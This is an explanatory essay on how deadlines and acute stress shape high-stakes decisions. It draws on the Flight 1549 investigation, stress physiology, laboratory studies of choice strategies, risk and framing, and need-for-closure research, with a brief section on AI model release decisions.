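# How Time Pressure and Acute Stress Affect High-Stakes Decisions

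## Time pressure, stress and decision quality defined

Time pressure and acute stress affect many high-stakes decisions, such as those of a pilot with failing engines, a cabinet answering an ultimatum, or a regulator with a week left to rule on a drug. Psychologists, physiologists, management researchers and accident investigators have studied how these conditions change decisions, mostly in what people attend to, how many options they weigh and which checks they skip. Their findings are hard to compare, partly because "pressure" can mean a short time limit, the feeling of being rushed, or the body's reaction to a threat. These can occur together, as they did in one well-documented emergency.

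### Flight 1549

On January 15, 2009, an Airbus A320 with 155 people on board left New York's LaGuardia Airport, hit a flock of Canada geese at about 3,000 feet and lost nearly all thrust in both engines. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed it on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and everyone survived. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the flight almost second by second in *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010).

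Sullenberger took the controls 12 seconds after the strike and called for the engine failure checklist five seconds later. A minute after the strike, he told air traffic control that they might not make LaGuardia and could end up in the river. He ruled out Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey, a little over a minute later, and three seconds after that he said the plane was going into the Hudson. He did not try LaGuardia first because he considered turning back an "irrevocable choice". If the plane came up short, he would have had nowhere else to go.

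A time constraint is a limit on the time available for a decision, whether or not the decider feels it. Sullenberger's came from his altitude and the distance an A320 can glide. Time pressure is the feeling of having too little time, which arises when a task seems to need more time than the constraint allows. Sullenberger felt it too, and told HistoryNet that he knew he "didn't have time to do everything I needed to do". An acute stress response is a bodily and mental response to a threat or demand, lasting minutes to hours. Sullenberger remembered his pulse shooting up and his field of perception narrowing, and a few weeks after the flight he told CBS News in *Flight 1549* (2009) that he had to "force calm on the situation".

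### Pressure without a tighter limit, and limits without stress

A time constraint can be severe before anyone feels it. In 1998 the crew of Swissair flight 111 noticed what seemed to be a minor smoke problem. The aircraft crashed about 20 minutes later, and the checklist the crew tried to use would have taken 20 to 30 minutes, according to the NTSB's account of Flight 1549.

People can also feel time pressure when the time limit stays the same. In *Perceived time pressure and the Iowa Gambling Task*, DeDonno and Demaree (2008) had 163 students draw 100 cards from four decks. Two of the decks pay more per card but lose money overall, while the other two pay less per card but make money overall. All the students were told to choose within two seconds. One group was told that this was usually enough time to learn the task, and the other that it usually wasn't. On average, the first group drew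 22.5 more cards from the profitable decks than from the losing ones, compared with 9.1 more in the second group, a gap of a little under half a standard deviation. DeDonno and Demaree did not measure how rushed the students felt, and some of the gap may be discouragement, because telling people the time is too short also tells them to expect to fail.

How rushed people feel depends on how the time a task seems to need compares with the time available. *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, by Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello, models this comparison in three ways, as a ratio, a difference or a relative difference. The choice of model matters. Someone who needs ten minutes and has five is five minutes short, and so is someone who needs ten hours and has nine hours and 55 minutes, but the first person has only half the time required.

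Time pressure alone does little to the body, at least as measured by cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress. Dickerson and Kemeny (2004), in *Acute Stressors and Cortisol Responses*, pooled 208 laboratory studies of cortisol. Two of the experiments, both by Steptoe and colleagues, compared the same kind of task with and without time pressure. In the smaller one, with 20 people, cortisol rose by 0.11 standard deviations with time pressure and 0.01 without. In the other, with 66 people, it fell by 0.06 in both conditions. These experiments are small and cortisol is only part of the stress response, but the rest of the analysis fits them. Cortisol rose most when other people were judging the performance (0.67 standard deviations, against 0.15 when nobody was) and when participants could not succeed whatever they did (0.52 against 0.16). A speech in front of unfriendly judges is enough to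 raise cortisol without a deadline. When a real deadline does produce a large hormonal response, much of it probably comes from being judged and from losing control.

Researchers also can't rely on simply asking people how stressed they are. In *Acute psychosocial stress*, Campbell and Ehlert (2012) reviewed 49 studies that used the standard laboratory stress test, and only about a quarter found a significant correlation between felt stress and cortisol. Many such studies are too small to detect a weak correlation. In *Multimodal stress assessment*, Ringgold, Burkhardt and colleagues tested 105 people and found a significant correlation of 0.26, which leaves over 90% of the variation in cortisol unexplained. They found no significant correlation between felt stress and heart rate.

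### Two stress systems

The body responds to a threat through two systems that act at very different speeds. The faster one, the sympathetic nervous system, triggers the release of adrenaline and noradrenaline within seconds. These raise heart rate and blood pressure, speed up breathing and sharpen alertness. The response settles soon after the threat has gone.

The slow stress response begins when the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, signals the pituitary gland. The pituitary then signals the adrenal glands above the kidneys, which release cortisol, a hormone that frees up stored energy. The first rise in cortisol takes several minutes, and Dickerson and Kemeny put the peak at 21 to 40 minutes after the stressor begins. Levels then take about an hour to fall back, sometimes longer, and *Acute Stress Alters Auditory Selective Attention in Humans Independent of HPA* notes that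 the hormone's effects on the brain can outlast the hormone.

On Flight 1549, Sullenberger chose the river, flew the approach and landed before cortisol could have had much effect. His narrowed attention came from the fast system. His cortisol would have peaked after the passengers were out of the plane. A committee that gets bad news and argues about it for an hour, by contrast, may reach its decision at about the time cortisol is highest. Laboratory results on "stress" therefore depend heavily on when the experimenter asked for the decision.

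Chronic stress, which continues for weeks, months or years, is different from acute stress. In some respects, according to the same work on attention, "the only aspect shared between both states is the term stress". *If it goes up, must it come down* (2007), a meta-analysis of chronic stress, found that activity in the cortisol system is high when a stressor begins and falls over time. A 20-minute experiment is not a sound basis for judging how a bad year affects a product team.

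### Judging a decision by process and by outcome

Decision quality can mean process quality or outcome quality. Process quality is how soundly the decision was made, given what the decider knew and could have found out in time. Outcome quality is how good the result was, which also depends on luck. If a ferry had crossed the plane's path in the last few seconds, Sullenberger would have made the same decision for the same reasons, and people would have died. The NTSB credited survival partly to the crew's decisions and partly to the "fortuitous" use of an aircraft equipped for long flights over water.

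A bad process can also lead to a good outcome, and people are more likely to miss this error. The NTSB had pilots fly the same engine failure in a simulator and turn for an airport immediately. Of 15 usable runs, eight landed safely. A captain who turned back without stopping to think might therefore well have landed safely, and newspapers would have praised the quick reflexes. The other seven runs ended short of a runway, and the direct route back to LaGuardia crosses Manhattan. The immediate turn was also unrealistic, because a crew needs time to recognize what has happened. In the single run that allowed 35 seconds for this, the pilot did not reach the runway. One run is weak evidence, but nearly half the attempts failed even without a delay, so the NTSB's conclusion that the river gave the best chance of survival looks right.

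Few decisions can be scored this way. In the card experiment, researchers can score every choice because they know which decks pay. After a merger or a military strike, nobody can see how the other option would have turned out, so researchers judge the process by how many alternatives people considered, how much information they looked at and which checks they completed. That assumes more is better, which wasn't true on Flight 1549. Airbus had written the three-page engine failure checklist for failures above 20,000 feet. The first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, followed it properly and spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that no pilot could have restarted, and the crew never reached the part about landing on water.

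### Adapting to a limit, or deciding worse than it requires

A decision made in three minutes will usually be worse than the best one that somebody could reach in three days. The time limit makes that loss of quality unavoidable. Adaptation means changing the process to keep any further loss small, for instance by dropping the least useful steps first. Degradation means losing more quality than the limit requires.

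Sullenberger did both. Within seconds of the strike he started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity, although that step was far down the checklist and the crew never reached it. The NTSB found that this preserved the plane's electrical power and its automatic protection against stalling. He told HistoryNet that he did only the highest-priority items and ignored the rest. This process was cruder than the manual's but better suited to the time he had.

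According to the flight recorder, Sullenberger's plane was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest recommended speed during the last 200 feet, though he believed he had kept a safe speed all the way down. The low speed contributed to a hard landing and a damaged fuselage. Reading an airspeed display takes a moment, so the time limit alone does not explain the lapse. The NTSB attributed it partly to workload, stress and "task saturation".

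It is uncertain how much stress affected the landing. Airbus had ranked the cockpit's audible alerts by priority to avoid overloading pilots, and the ground-proximity warnings blocked the low-speed one. The flight software also damped Sullenberger's final attempts to raise the nose. Landing an A320 on water without engines is very hard. In 11 of 12 simulator attempts, pilots who expected the failure and faced no danger came down at angles between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees, against a target of half a degree. Sullenberger's angle of 3.4 degrees was within that range, so his landing was close to an unstressed pilot's. He was too generous, though, when he later told HistoryNet that the NTSB had verified every choice the crew made as the one that led to the best outcome.

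Separating the two losses requires a benchmark for what a competent person could have done in the same time. The card experiment has one built in because both groups had the same limit, so the limit itself cannot explain any of the gap between them. *The impact of time limitation* reports a similar result from an experiment in which people chose which queue to join. Some participants did worse because there was a limit, not because of how strict it was.

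Only more time can reduce the loss in decision quality caused by a time limit itself, but training, better tools or a simpler procedure can reduce degradation without adding time. After Flight 1549, for example, the NTSB recommended a short checklist for engine failures at low altitude.

### Release decisions at AI companies

Some people argue that AI companies should set their safety conditions before a model is finished, because judgment will degrade as launch approaches. On this view, the same people looking at the same test results would decide less well close to a launch date than they would have months earlier. If that is true, a rule written early could be better than a judgment made late. If people mostly adapt well to deadlines, the rule may just commit the company to conditions it chose when it knew least about the model. Evidence from cockpits and card games does not settle the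 question, because launch decisions are made over weeks, in groups, with competitors and investors watching.

A release decision is the choice of whether, when and under what safeguards to make an AI model available. It has four parts. Staff or outside evaluators test the model for dangerous abilities and bad behavior. Someone interprets the results, including how much a hurried test can rule out. Engineers and managers choose safeguards, such as monitoring or access limits. Then an authorized person or committee decides to release, restrict or wait. A deadline can affect each part differently. Cutting testing from six weeks to two gives decision makers less information even if everyone stays calm. Degradation would be interpreting an ambiguous result as good news because the launch is near.

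### Kinds of evidence

Seven kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and none of them is good at everything.

| Evidence | What researchers can learn from it | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiments | Whether a deadline or stressor causes a change, because the experimenter assigns it at random and often knows the right answer | Volunteers, often students, make small choices within minutes |
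| Surveys | How rushed or overloaded people in real jobs feel, and for how long | People judge their own performance poorly, as Sullenberger did with his airspeed |
| Crisis histories | How leaders decided when the stakes were real | Cases are few, and participants shaped much of the record |
| Studies of experts | How far skill makes up for lost time | Skill in a familiar task may not carry over to a new one |
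| Approval records | Whether large numbers of real decisions changed near a deadline | Harder cases may be the ones that run late |
| Organizational studies | How a threat changes who gets information and who decides | Threatened organizations differ from others in many ways at once |
| Accident investigations | The exact sequence of events, sometimes with recordings and simulator tests | Investigators know the ending before they start |

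Accident investigations also miss most cases in which a team skips a check to meet a deadline and no accident follows, so nobody can learn from accident reports alone how often skipped checks do harm.

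## Deadlines and choice strategies in the laboratory

People who have to answer sooner make more mistakes. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off, and it appears even in very simple tasks, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is mostly moving. The standard tool for putting numbers on it is the drift-diffusion model, which treats a choice between two answers as a gradual build-up of evidence. On average the evidence moves toward the right answer at a rate *v*, but it also jumps around at random, and *s* measures how much. The person stops and answers when the evidence has moved a distance *a* from its starting point in either direction. If the random jumps have carried it the wrong way by then, the answer is wrong. Two formulas follow:

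- error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2av/s²))
- mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

Extra time prevents many errors at first but soon very few. Suppose *v* and *s* are both 1. With *a* at 1, the person errs in 12% of decisions and takes 0.76 units of time on average. Halving *a* to 0.5 cuts the time to 0.23 units and raises errors to 27%. Doubling it to 2 raises the time to 1.93 units and cuts errors to about 2%. Raising it to 3 adds about one more unit of time and lowers errors by less than two percentage points.

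Harder questions take much longer to answer accurately. If the evidence is only half as clear (*v* = 0.5), the person needs 3.05 units of time to get errors down to 12%, four times as long as at *v* = 1. A deadline that does little harm on an easy question can therefore cause many errors on a hard one, and whoever sets the deadline often doesn't know in advance how hard the question will be.

In this model, a person who responds to a deadline by lowering *a* loses only the accuracy that the limit makes unavoidable. Degradation would appear as a lower *v* or a higher *s*, because the person would then gain less information per second. *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking* (Olschewski and Rieskamp, 2021) reports that Dror and colleagues fitted a related model to risky choices in 1999 and concluded that time pressure lowered the bound.

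### Choosing between options that differ in several ways

Most consequential choices involve several options and several considerations, so the decision-maker also needs a way to combine the considerations. Suppose a manager has to hire one of three candidates, each scored out of 10 on four qualities. The numbers in brackets are weights that measure how important each quality is.

| Candidate | Leadership (0.4) | Creativity (0.3) | Experience (0.2) | Motivation (0.1) | Weighted total |
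|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.0 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7.2 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7.3 |

The totals come from a compensatory strategy, which lets strength on one attribute make up for weakness on another. The manager multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, so A gets 0.4 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 5.0. C wins narrowly. A heuristic is a simple rule that ignores part of the available information, such as hiring whoever scores highest on the most important attribute. That rule picks A, whose total is the lowest by a wide margin.

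The same heuristic does well when one attribute has most of the weight. With weights of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the totals are 7.25 for A, 7.0 for B and 5.55 for C, so A is the best choice. Another heuristic, adding up the scores and ignoring the weights, picks C in both cases, which is the best choice with the original weights but the worst with the new ones. A manager who has no time to calculate the weighted totals needs to know roughly how unequal the weights are before choosing a shortcut.

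*A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice* (Bettman, Johnson and Payne, 1988) breaks strategies down into elementary mental steps, such as reading a number, comparing two numbers, adding and multiplying. Counting these steps gives an estimate of how much time a shortcut saves. To weigh and add, the manager reads four weights and four scores for each candidate, multiplies four times and adds three times. That is 15 steps per candidate, or 45 for all three, and two comparisons of the totals make 47. To choose by the most important attribute, the manager reads four weights, makes three comparisons to find the largest, reads three leadership scores and compares them twice, for a total of 12 steps. Bettman and colleagues also count each discarded option as a step, which would add a few to both totals.

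These counts correspond to real effort. Bettman and colleagues trained people to use six strategies and had them use each one for 20 hiring-style decisions, with up to six candidates and four attributes. A sum of the steps, with a separate weight for each kind, predicted well how long people took and how hard they said the decision was.

If time runs out, a manager who weighs and adds can end up hiring whoever is first on the list. With time for only 20 steps, the manager will finish A, get five steps into B and have to hire A. If the list had started with C, the manager would have hired C.

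### A simulation of choosing against a limit

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) simulated choice strategies under time limits in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, a US Navy-funded report that became a journal article in 1988. They programmed ten strategies and ran each one on 200 random problems in each of 288 conditions. The problems had two, five or eight options and two, five or eight attributes, with attribute weights that were either similar or very unequal. Each time limit was set as a maximum number of steps. When the steps ran out, the program chose the best option found so far or, for strategies that work by elimination, picked at random from the remaining options.

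They scored each strategy on a scale where choosing at random gets 0 and weighing and adding everything with no limit gets 1. In the hiring example, a random pick is worth 6.5 on average and the best candidate 7.3, so hiring B would score 0.875. Hiring A would score about −1.9, because A is much worse than a random pick.

In elimination by aspects, the decider sets a minimum for the most important attribute, drops every option below it, and repeats this for the next attribute until one option is left. The scores below are for limits of 150 and 50 steps. Weighing and adding takes 160 steps on average without a limit.

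| Strategy | Similar weights, 150 steps | Similar weights, 50 steps | Very unequal weights, 150 steps | Very unequal weights, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh and add everything | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Add scores, ignore weights | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Most important attribute only | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Eliminate down to three, then weigh and add | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.48 |

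Weighing and adding does best under the loose time limit and worst under the tight one, because time runs out after a thorough look at only some of the options. Payne and colleagues concluded that under a severe limit, a quick, rough look at every option works better than a careful look at some of them.

The figures in the table come from problems in which one option could be worse than another on every attribute. Payne and colleagues also tested problems without such options. There, adding without weights fell to 0.26 or lower at 50 steps, while elimination by aspects still scored 0.48 with similar weights and 0.61 with unequal ones. This matters in practice because shortlists tend to resemble these harder problems, on which adding without weights is least reliable. Somebody has already removed the obviously bad options, and each one left is better than the others at something.

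### Speeding up, dropping information, changing strategy

Payne and colleagues then tested whether people behave as the simulation suggests they should. Sixteen Duke undergraduates each made 40 choices among four gambles, and at the end a computer played out one of their choices for real money, up to $9.99. The screen hid each payoff and probability in a box that opened when the mouse moved into it. Only one box opened at a time, so the computer could record what the students looked at, in what order and for how long. Half of the choices had no time limit, and the other half had a 15-second limit, shown by a shrinking clock on the screen.

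Under the time limit, the students opened 17 boxes per choice instead of 35 and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67. Researchers call this faster handling of items "acceleration." The students also gave 40% of their looking time to the most likely outcome, up from 37%, and 29% to the probabilities, up from 25%. This is "filtration," which means concentrating on the information that seems most important and dropping the rest.

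Payne and colleagues also reported that the students changed strategy, moving slightly away from studying one gamble at a time and toward comparing all the gambles on one attribute, as someone would who chose by the most important attribute or used elimination by aspects. The evidence for this change is much weaker. On a scale from −1 (all comparison by attribute) to +1 (all study of single gambles), the average moved from −0.22 to −0.28, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The change in a separate measure, how unevenly students spread their time across the attributes, was statistically significant.

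In a further experiment, ten students had 25 seconds. They sped up and showed weak signs of filtration, but showed no change in strategy. Payne and colleagues inferred that as a time limit tightens, people first speed up, then drop information, and change strategy only when the limit is severe. This order is plausible, since each step departs further from what the person would do with unlimited time. But it rests on comparing two small groups of different people, and ten students are too few to rule out a change in strategy.

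Over the first half of the session, the students scored 0.33 for accuracy with the 15-second limit and 0.63 without it. Over the second half, they scored 0.63 with the limit and 0.61 without it. Practice eliminated the loss, and the 25-second group showed a similar pattern. Payne and colleagues saw this as encouraging evidence about human rationality, which seems fair for people who make the same kind of choice dozens of times.

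Other studies have also found filtration. Payne and colleagues cite Peter Wright's *The Harassed Decision Maker* (1974), in which people under time pressure gave more weight to the most important information. Ben Zur and Breznitz reported in 1981 that hurried people spent less time on each item, shifted toward the more important information and chose less risky gambles. In both studies, hurried people also gave more weight to negative information. That is a sensible way to save time if one serious fault is enough to rule an option out, but a poor one if every option has faults and the decider stops at whichever is easiest to see.

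Jörg Rieskamp and Ulrich Hoffrage found in 1999 that under time pressure, people judging which option ranked higher on some measure searched for less information and compared options attribute by attribute. More recently, *Heuristic satisficing inferential decision making in human and robot active perception* modeled how many of four clues people used to make a judgment. The best-fitting model used all four clues without time pressure, three under moderate pressure and two under intense pressure. Beck and colleagues (2016) also found, in *Satisficing in split-second decision making is characterized by strategic cue discounting*, that people discounted some clues in split-second decisions.

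### Why a rule that uses less information can be slower

The accounts so far assume that a strategy with less information to process takes less time. *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both* (Bobadilla-Suarez and Love, 2017) showed that this can be false by comparing two heuristics. With take-the-best, a person checks the most reliable clue and moves on to the next only if the options tie. With tallying, a person counts how many clues favor each option, regardless of reliability. Take-the-best usually requires far fewer clues.

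In Bobadilla-Suarez and Love's first experiment, 206 people recruited online used seven made-up economic indicators to judge which of two developing countries would have the higher GDP. Each person learned one of the heuristics, completed 72 practice problems with feedback, and then took tests with no time limit and with a two-second limit. Green ticks, red crosses or equals signs showed which country was ahead on each indicator, and the indicators appeared in a new order every time.

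People using tallying followed their rule as well in two seconds as they did without a limit. People using take-the-best followed theirs much less well under the limit, when only a version of the rule that used a single clue predicted their choices better than chance. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love excluded 26 of the 99 people in the take-the-best group, mostly for failing to master the rule in practice or missing too many deadlines, but only one of the 107 in the tallying group.

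Take-the-best uses little information, but when the indicators were in random order, users had to remember which one mattered most and search a list for it, while people tallying could see the balance of green and red almost at a glance. In a second experiment with 194 people, Bobadilla-Suarez and Love listed the indicators in order of reliability and replaced the colored marks with words such as "better" and "worse". The result reversed, and the tallying group performed badly under the time limit.

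In the hiring example, too, seven of the 12 steps in choosing by the most important attribute are spent finding out which attribute that is. If the manager's form lists attributes in order of importance, with leadership first, five steps are enough. How quick a shortcut is therefore depends partly on how the information is laid out. On Flight 1549, the step that kept the aircraft's electrical power on was far down the checklist, and Sullenberger saved time only because he didn't have to look for it.

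Bobadilla-Suarez and Love told people which heuristic to use, so the experiments don't show which one people would pick for themselves. They also scored people on following the rule, not on making good judgments. Still, the experiments are a serious problem for predicting behavior by counting steps and assuming every step takes the same time, as the simulation did.

### Do hurried people take more risks?

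Time pressure reduced risk-taking in 61.5% of the 213 effects that Belli, Carrillat and colleagues (2024) collected in *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, and increased it in 38.5%. The effects came from 83 papers covering 65,574 people. (Consumer Researcher's summary of the paper reverses the two percentages.) Because these percentages count a tiny effect the same as a large one, they don't show that caution is the usual response to time pressure.

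Belli and colleagues explained much of the disagreement with features of the experiments:

- **The kind of limit.** Comparing a limit with no limit at all produced more risk-taking than comparing a tight limit with a loose one. An ambiguous limit produced less risk-taking than an objective one.
- **How visible the bad outcomes are.** People took fewer risks under time pressure when they read a description of the odds than when they learned the odds by trial and error, and fewer when the problem was framed in terms of losses.
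- **How serious the bad outcomes are.** People who had to pick one option took fewer risks than people who only reported their attitude to risk.
- **How exposed the person is.** National culture made no difference by itself, but it changed the effect of loss framing. Consumer Researcher gives India and the United States as contrasting examples, with hurried people in places like India becoming more willing to gamble over losses, and people in places like the US less willing.

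Some of the disagreement may also come from treating mistakes as preferences. A person who usually avoids the riskier gamble might pick it 36% of the time. If time pressure makes that person's choices more random, the rate moves toward 50% and the person seems bolder. Someone who usually prefers the riskier gamble will likewise seem more cautious. Olschewski and Rieskamp tried to separate this randomness from real changes in preference. They had 43 people in one experiment and 60 in another choose between pairs of gambles, with either 30 seconds per choice or a tight limit of two seconds in the first experiment and about four in the second. Under the tight limit, the share of risky choices rose from 36% to 40% in the first experiment and from 34% to 38% in the second.

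They then fitted a model in which the appeal of a gamble is its expected value plus β times its standard deviation, which measures how spread out the payoffs are. A negative β means the person dislikes risk. The chance of choosing gamble *y* over gamble *x* is Φ((U(y) − U(x))/θ), where U is the appeal, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and θ measures noise in the choices. In the first experiment, time pressure raised θ from 0.15 to 0.32 and left β about the same. For two gambles whose appeal differs by 0.2 on the model's scale, this raises the chance of picking the less appealing one from 9% to 27%. In the second experiment, θ rose less, from 0.26 to 0.36, and β again showed no reliable change.

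Olschewski and Rieskamp also included gambles that were worse than the alternative in every respect, so choosing one was an error whatever a person's taste for risk. When the bad gamble was the riskier one, people chose it 3.3% of the time with 30 seconds to decide and 9.7% of the time under the tight limit. The pattern extends beyond deadlines. Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022) pooled many studies of people who differ in cognitive ability and reached the conclusion in their title, *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*.

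The same data are relevant to the claim that people change strategy under severe time limits. In the first experiment, the model's estimated probability that a person was using a simple, non-compensatory rule was 4% with plenty of time and 23% with two seconds. In the second, it rose from 21% to 38%, but the increase was not statistically reliable. So even with two seconds, most people seem to have kept weighing all the information, but did it less well.

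Noise does not explain every result. Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking*, ran four experiments with about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria. Each person chose between a sure amount and a 50-50 gamble, either within seven seconds or after a compulsory wait of seven or 20 seconds. For possible gains, the hurried group gambled 61% of the time and the waiting group 67%. For possible losses, the hurried group gambled 53% of the time and the waiting group 46%. Noise would have moved the hurried group's rate toward 50%, but in the American sample it was 63% for losses, compared with 54% for the waiting group.

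But it is not clear that the hurry caused the difference. In the last experiment, Kirchler and colleagues added a third group with no time rule. That group gambled on losses 45.4% of the time, practically the same as the hurried group (45.3%), while the waiting group did so 39.5% of the time. Having to wait changed people's choices. The seven-second limit probably put little pressure on people answering such simple questions, since they missed only a few percent of the deadlines. An experiment that compares only a hurried group with a delayed group can easily make an effect of the delay look like an effect of the deadline.

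Other researchers have found almost every combination of effects on gains and losses. *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options* reports the same pattern as Kirchler and colleagues, in which hurried people were more cautious about gains and bolder about losses. In *Tempus Fugit*, time pressure made no difference for gains and made people more cautious about losses. Wegier and Spaniol (2021), in *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions from Description*, also found more caution about losses when people read a description of the odds, with a weak tendency toward boldness about gains. Saqib and Chan argue that time pressure reverses people's usual preferences, because a hurried person fixes on the best possible gain or the worst possible loss and judges everything else against it. Knowing that someone faces a deadline is therefore not enough to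 predict whether they will take more risk or less.

### The wording of the options

Time pressure has a more consistent effect on framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcome is described as a gain or as a loss. Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021), in *Time to Pay Attention?*, replicated an earlier experiment that had found stronger framing effects under time pressure. A participant might start with 60 points and choose between a sure option and a gamble with a 25% chance of keeping everything and a 75% chance of losing everything. The sure option was worded as "keep 15" half of the time and "lose 45" the other half. Both wordings leave the participant with 15 points, which is also the gamble's average outcome.

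People took the sure option more often when it was worded as "keep", and this framing effect grew when they had one second to decide. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, also found larger framing effects under a one-second limit. Longer limits may not have this effect. In a pre-test for *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling*, a four-second limit made no detectable difference among 40 people, although a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a group that small.

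Many psychologists explain the growth by saying that a quick, emotional way of thinking responds to the wording, and a slower, more deliberate one corrects it if there is time. Roberts and colleagues tracked people's eyes and offered a different account. Under the limit, people looked first at the information most closely tied to reward and often decided before looking at the rest. Hurried people in the experiments by Gong and colleagues also looked at fewer things for less time. On this view, people run out of time to look, and no emotional response has to take over.

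The two accounts predict much the same choices, so the eye-tracking results don't rule out the emotional account. Roberts and colleagues claim only that attention may be sufficient to explain the effect. The difference matters because, if the problem is an incomplete search, showing people both wordings side by side might protect them without giving them more time.

### From seconds to weeks

The people in these experiments have seconds to decide, with a few dollars at stake and nobody watching. A committee with three weeks to make an important decision is in a very different situation, and some of the findings apply to it much better than others.

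The speed-accuracy trade-off also applies to decisions made over weeks, because stopping early leaves people with less evidence at any timescale, but the exact numbers from the laboratory do not carry over. The drift-diffusion model assumes that evidence arrives at a steady rate, whereas a team with weeks can put more people on the job, run tests side by side, or do the most informative test first. A team that halves its schedule could therefore lose far less than half of its evidence, but it could also lose the only part that mattered if some problems show up only after long use.

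A committee with three weeks to decide can use a spreadsheet to do all 47 steps of the hiring example instantly, so it has little need for simple rules to spare it the arithmetic. It is short of information to put in the spreadsheet. If filtration happens at that scale, it would consist of tests that nobody ran and questions that nobody asked, and the table might look complete by the time the committee met. Laboratory results make this plausible but don't show that it happens.

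The volunteers also had help that people making real decisions lack. Payne and colleagues printed the probabilities on the screen, and Bobadilla-Suarez and Love gave people a ranked list of the indicators to learn from. Filtration works well for someone who knows which information matters most. A committee has to work that out for itself, often while arguing about the answer, and under a deadline it may keep whatever information is familiar or already available. The experiments provide little evidence about how well hurried people judge which information matters most.

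The students in the 15-second experiment needed about 20 problems to recover their accuracy. Someone deciding on a merger or a product launch may face only a handful of such decisions in a career, so the better guide for them is the first half of the experiment, when the time limit cut the score by nearly 50%. Long experience may change this, as it seems to for strong chess players at fast time controls.

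Kocher, Schindler and colleagues (2019), in *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects*, found that people vary in how well they cope with time pressure and that cognitive ability helps predict this. Executives and pilots have been selected partly for coping with pressure, so they might do better than student volunteers. But they also face pressures that the volunteers don't, including acute stress on top of the time limit and a strong wish to have the matter settled.

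The findings on risk-taking apply least well outside the laboratory. In experiments, time pressure can increase or decrease risk-taking, depending on the type of time limit, the wording of the choice, how people learned the odds and the country they live in. Each of these factors takes a different form for a board with three weeks to decide and advisers who disagree, and no experiment has varied them at that scale.

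## Deadlines and the need for a quick answer

A committee with three weeks to decide may make up its mind after one. Reading faster, skipping items and switching to a simpler rule change how people use information while they are still looking at it, but not necessarily when they stop looking or whether they will reopen the question if something new turns up. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski has proposed that both of these depend on the need for closure, which is the desire for a definite answer and an end to uncertainty.

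### Seizing and freezing

Kruglanski (2004), in *The Psychology of Closed-Mindedness*, distinguishes wanting any answer from wanting a particular one. An admissions officer wants to know an applicant's test score, whatever it is, while the applicant's mother wants it to be high. A deadline strengthens the desire for any answer, because having one lets people act in time. Noise, fatigue, alcohol and boredom do the same by making further thought unpleasant. Fear of a serious mistake weakens the desire, as does expecting to have to justify the decision.

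What happens next depends on whether the person already has an opinion. People without one "seize" on the first information that promises an answer, and people with one "freeze" on it and resist anything that might unsettle it. Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated closing of the mind*, trace the two to a wish to reach an answer as soon as possible and a wish to keep it. Seizing can lead to premature closure, which means deciding before considering the available options or evidence. (Threatening people with electric shocks can also produce it.)

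In 1993 Kruglanski, Webster and Klem had people read about a lawsuit between an airline and a lumber company and then argue the case with an actor who took the other side. In half the sessions, a noisy printer ran in the room. The noise made people who had read no legal analysis, and so had little basis for an opinion, give way more easily and argue for less time. It made people who had read an analysis harder to persuade.

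Freezing is the main difference between this theory and an account of mental shortcuts. Suppose the manager from the hiring example runs out of time and settles on candidate A, but gets two more weeks before hiring anyone. A manager who used a shortcut only to save time should now go back and score everyone properly, while one who has frozen on A will leave the two weeks unused.

According to Kruglanski, people don't notice any of this, and whether they stop early or late, they feel they have considered about the right amount. In several of his experiments, people with a raised need for closure were more confident, apparently because they had thought of fewer alternatives. But in *Need for cognition and external information search*, 90 people in the Netherlands searched faster under time pressure and were less confident in their decisions.

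### The 1983 experiments

In *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, Kruglanski and Freund (1983) ran three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 women training as teachers in Israel. They varied whether participants were under time pressure and whether they expected someone to evaluate their judgment.

The first experiment examined the primacy effect, the tendency to judge a person mainly on what one learns first. Time pressure made the effect larger, and expecting to be held accountable made it smaller.

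In another experiment, trainee teachers graded the same composition, supposedly written by an eighth grader. Some saw the name Blumenthal, which suggested an Ashkenazi (European Jewish) family, and others saw Aboutbul, which suggested a Sephardi family from the Middle East or North Africa. Israeli stereotypes credited Ashkenazi Jews with more academic ability. The composition generally got 17 points fewer out of 100 under the name Aboutbul. The gap disappeared among trainees who both had no time pressure and expected to be evaluated. If hurry had only made grading more erratic, it would not have favored one name.

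The remaining experiment tested anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting number. A plan with seven steps, each 90% likely to work, has only a 48% chance of succeeding. People who start from 90% and adjust too little will overestimate that chance and underestimate the chance that at least one step fails. Participants compared the likelihood of such events. Time pressure generally increased both errors, and accountability reduced them. This experiment is probably the most relevant of the three for anyone approving a complicated project in a hurry.

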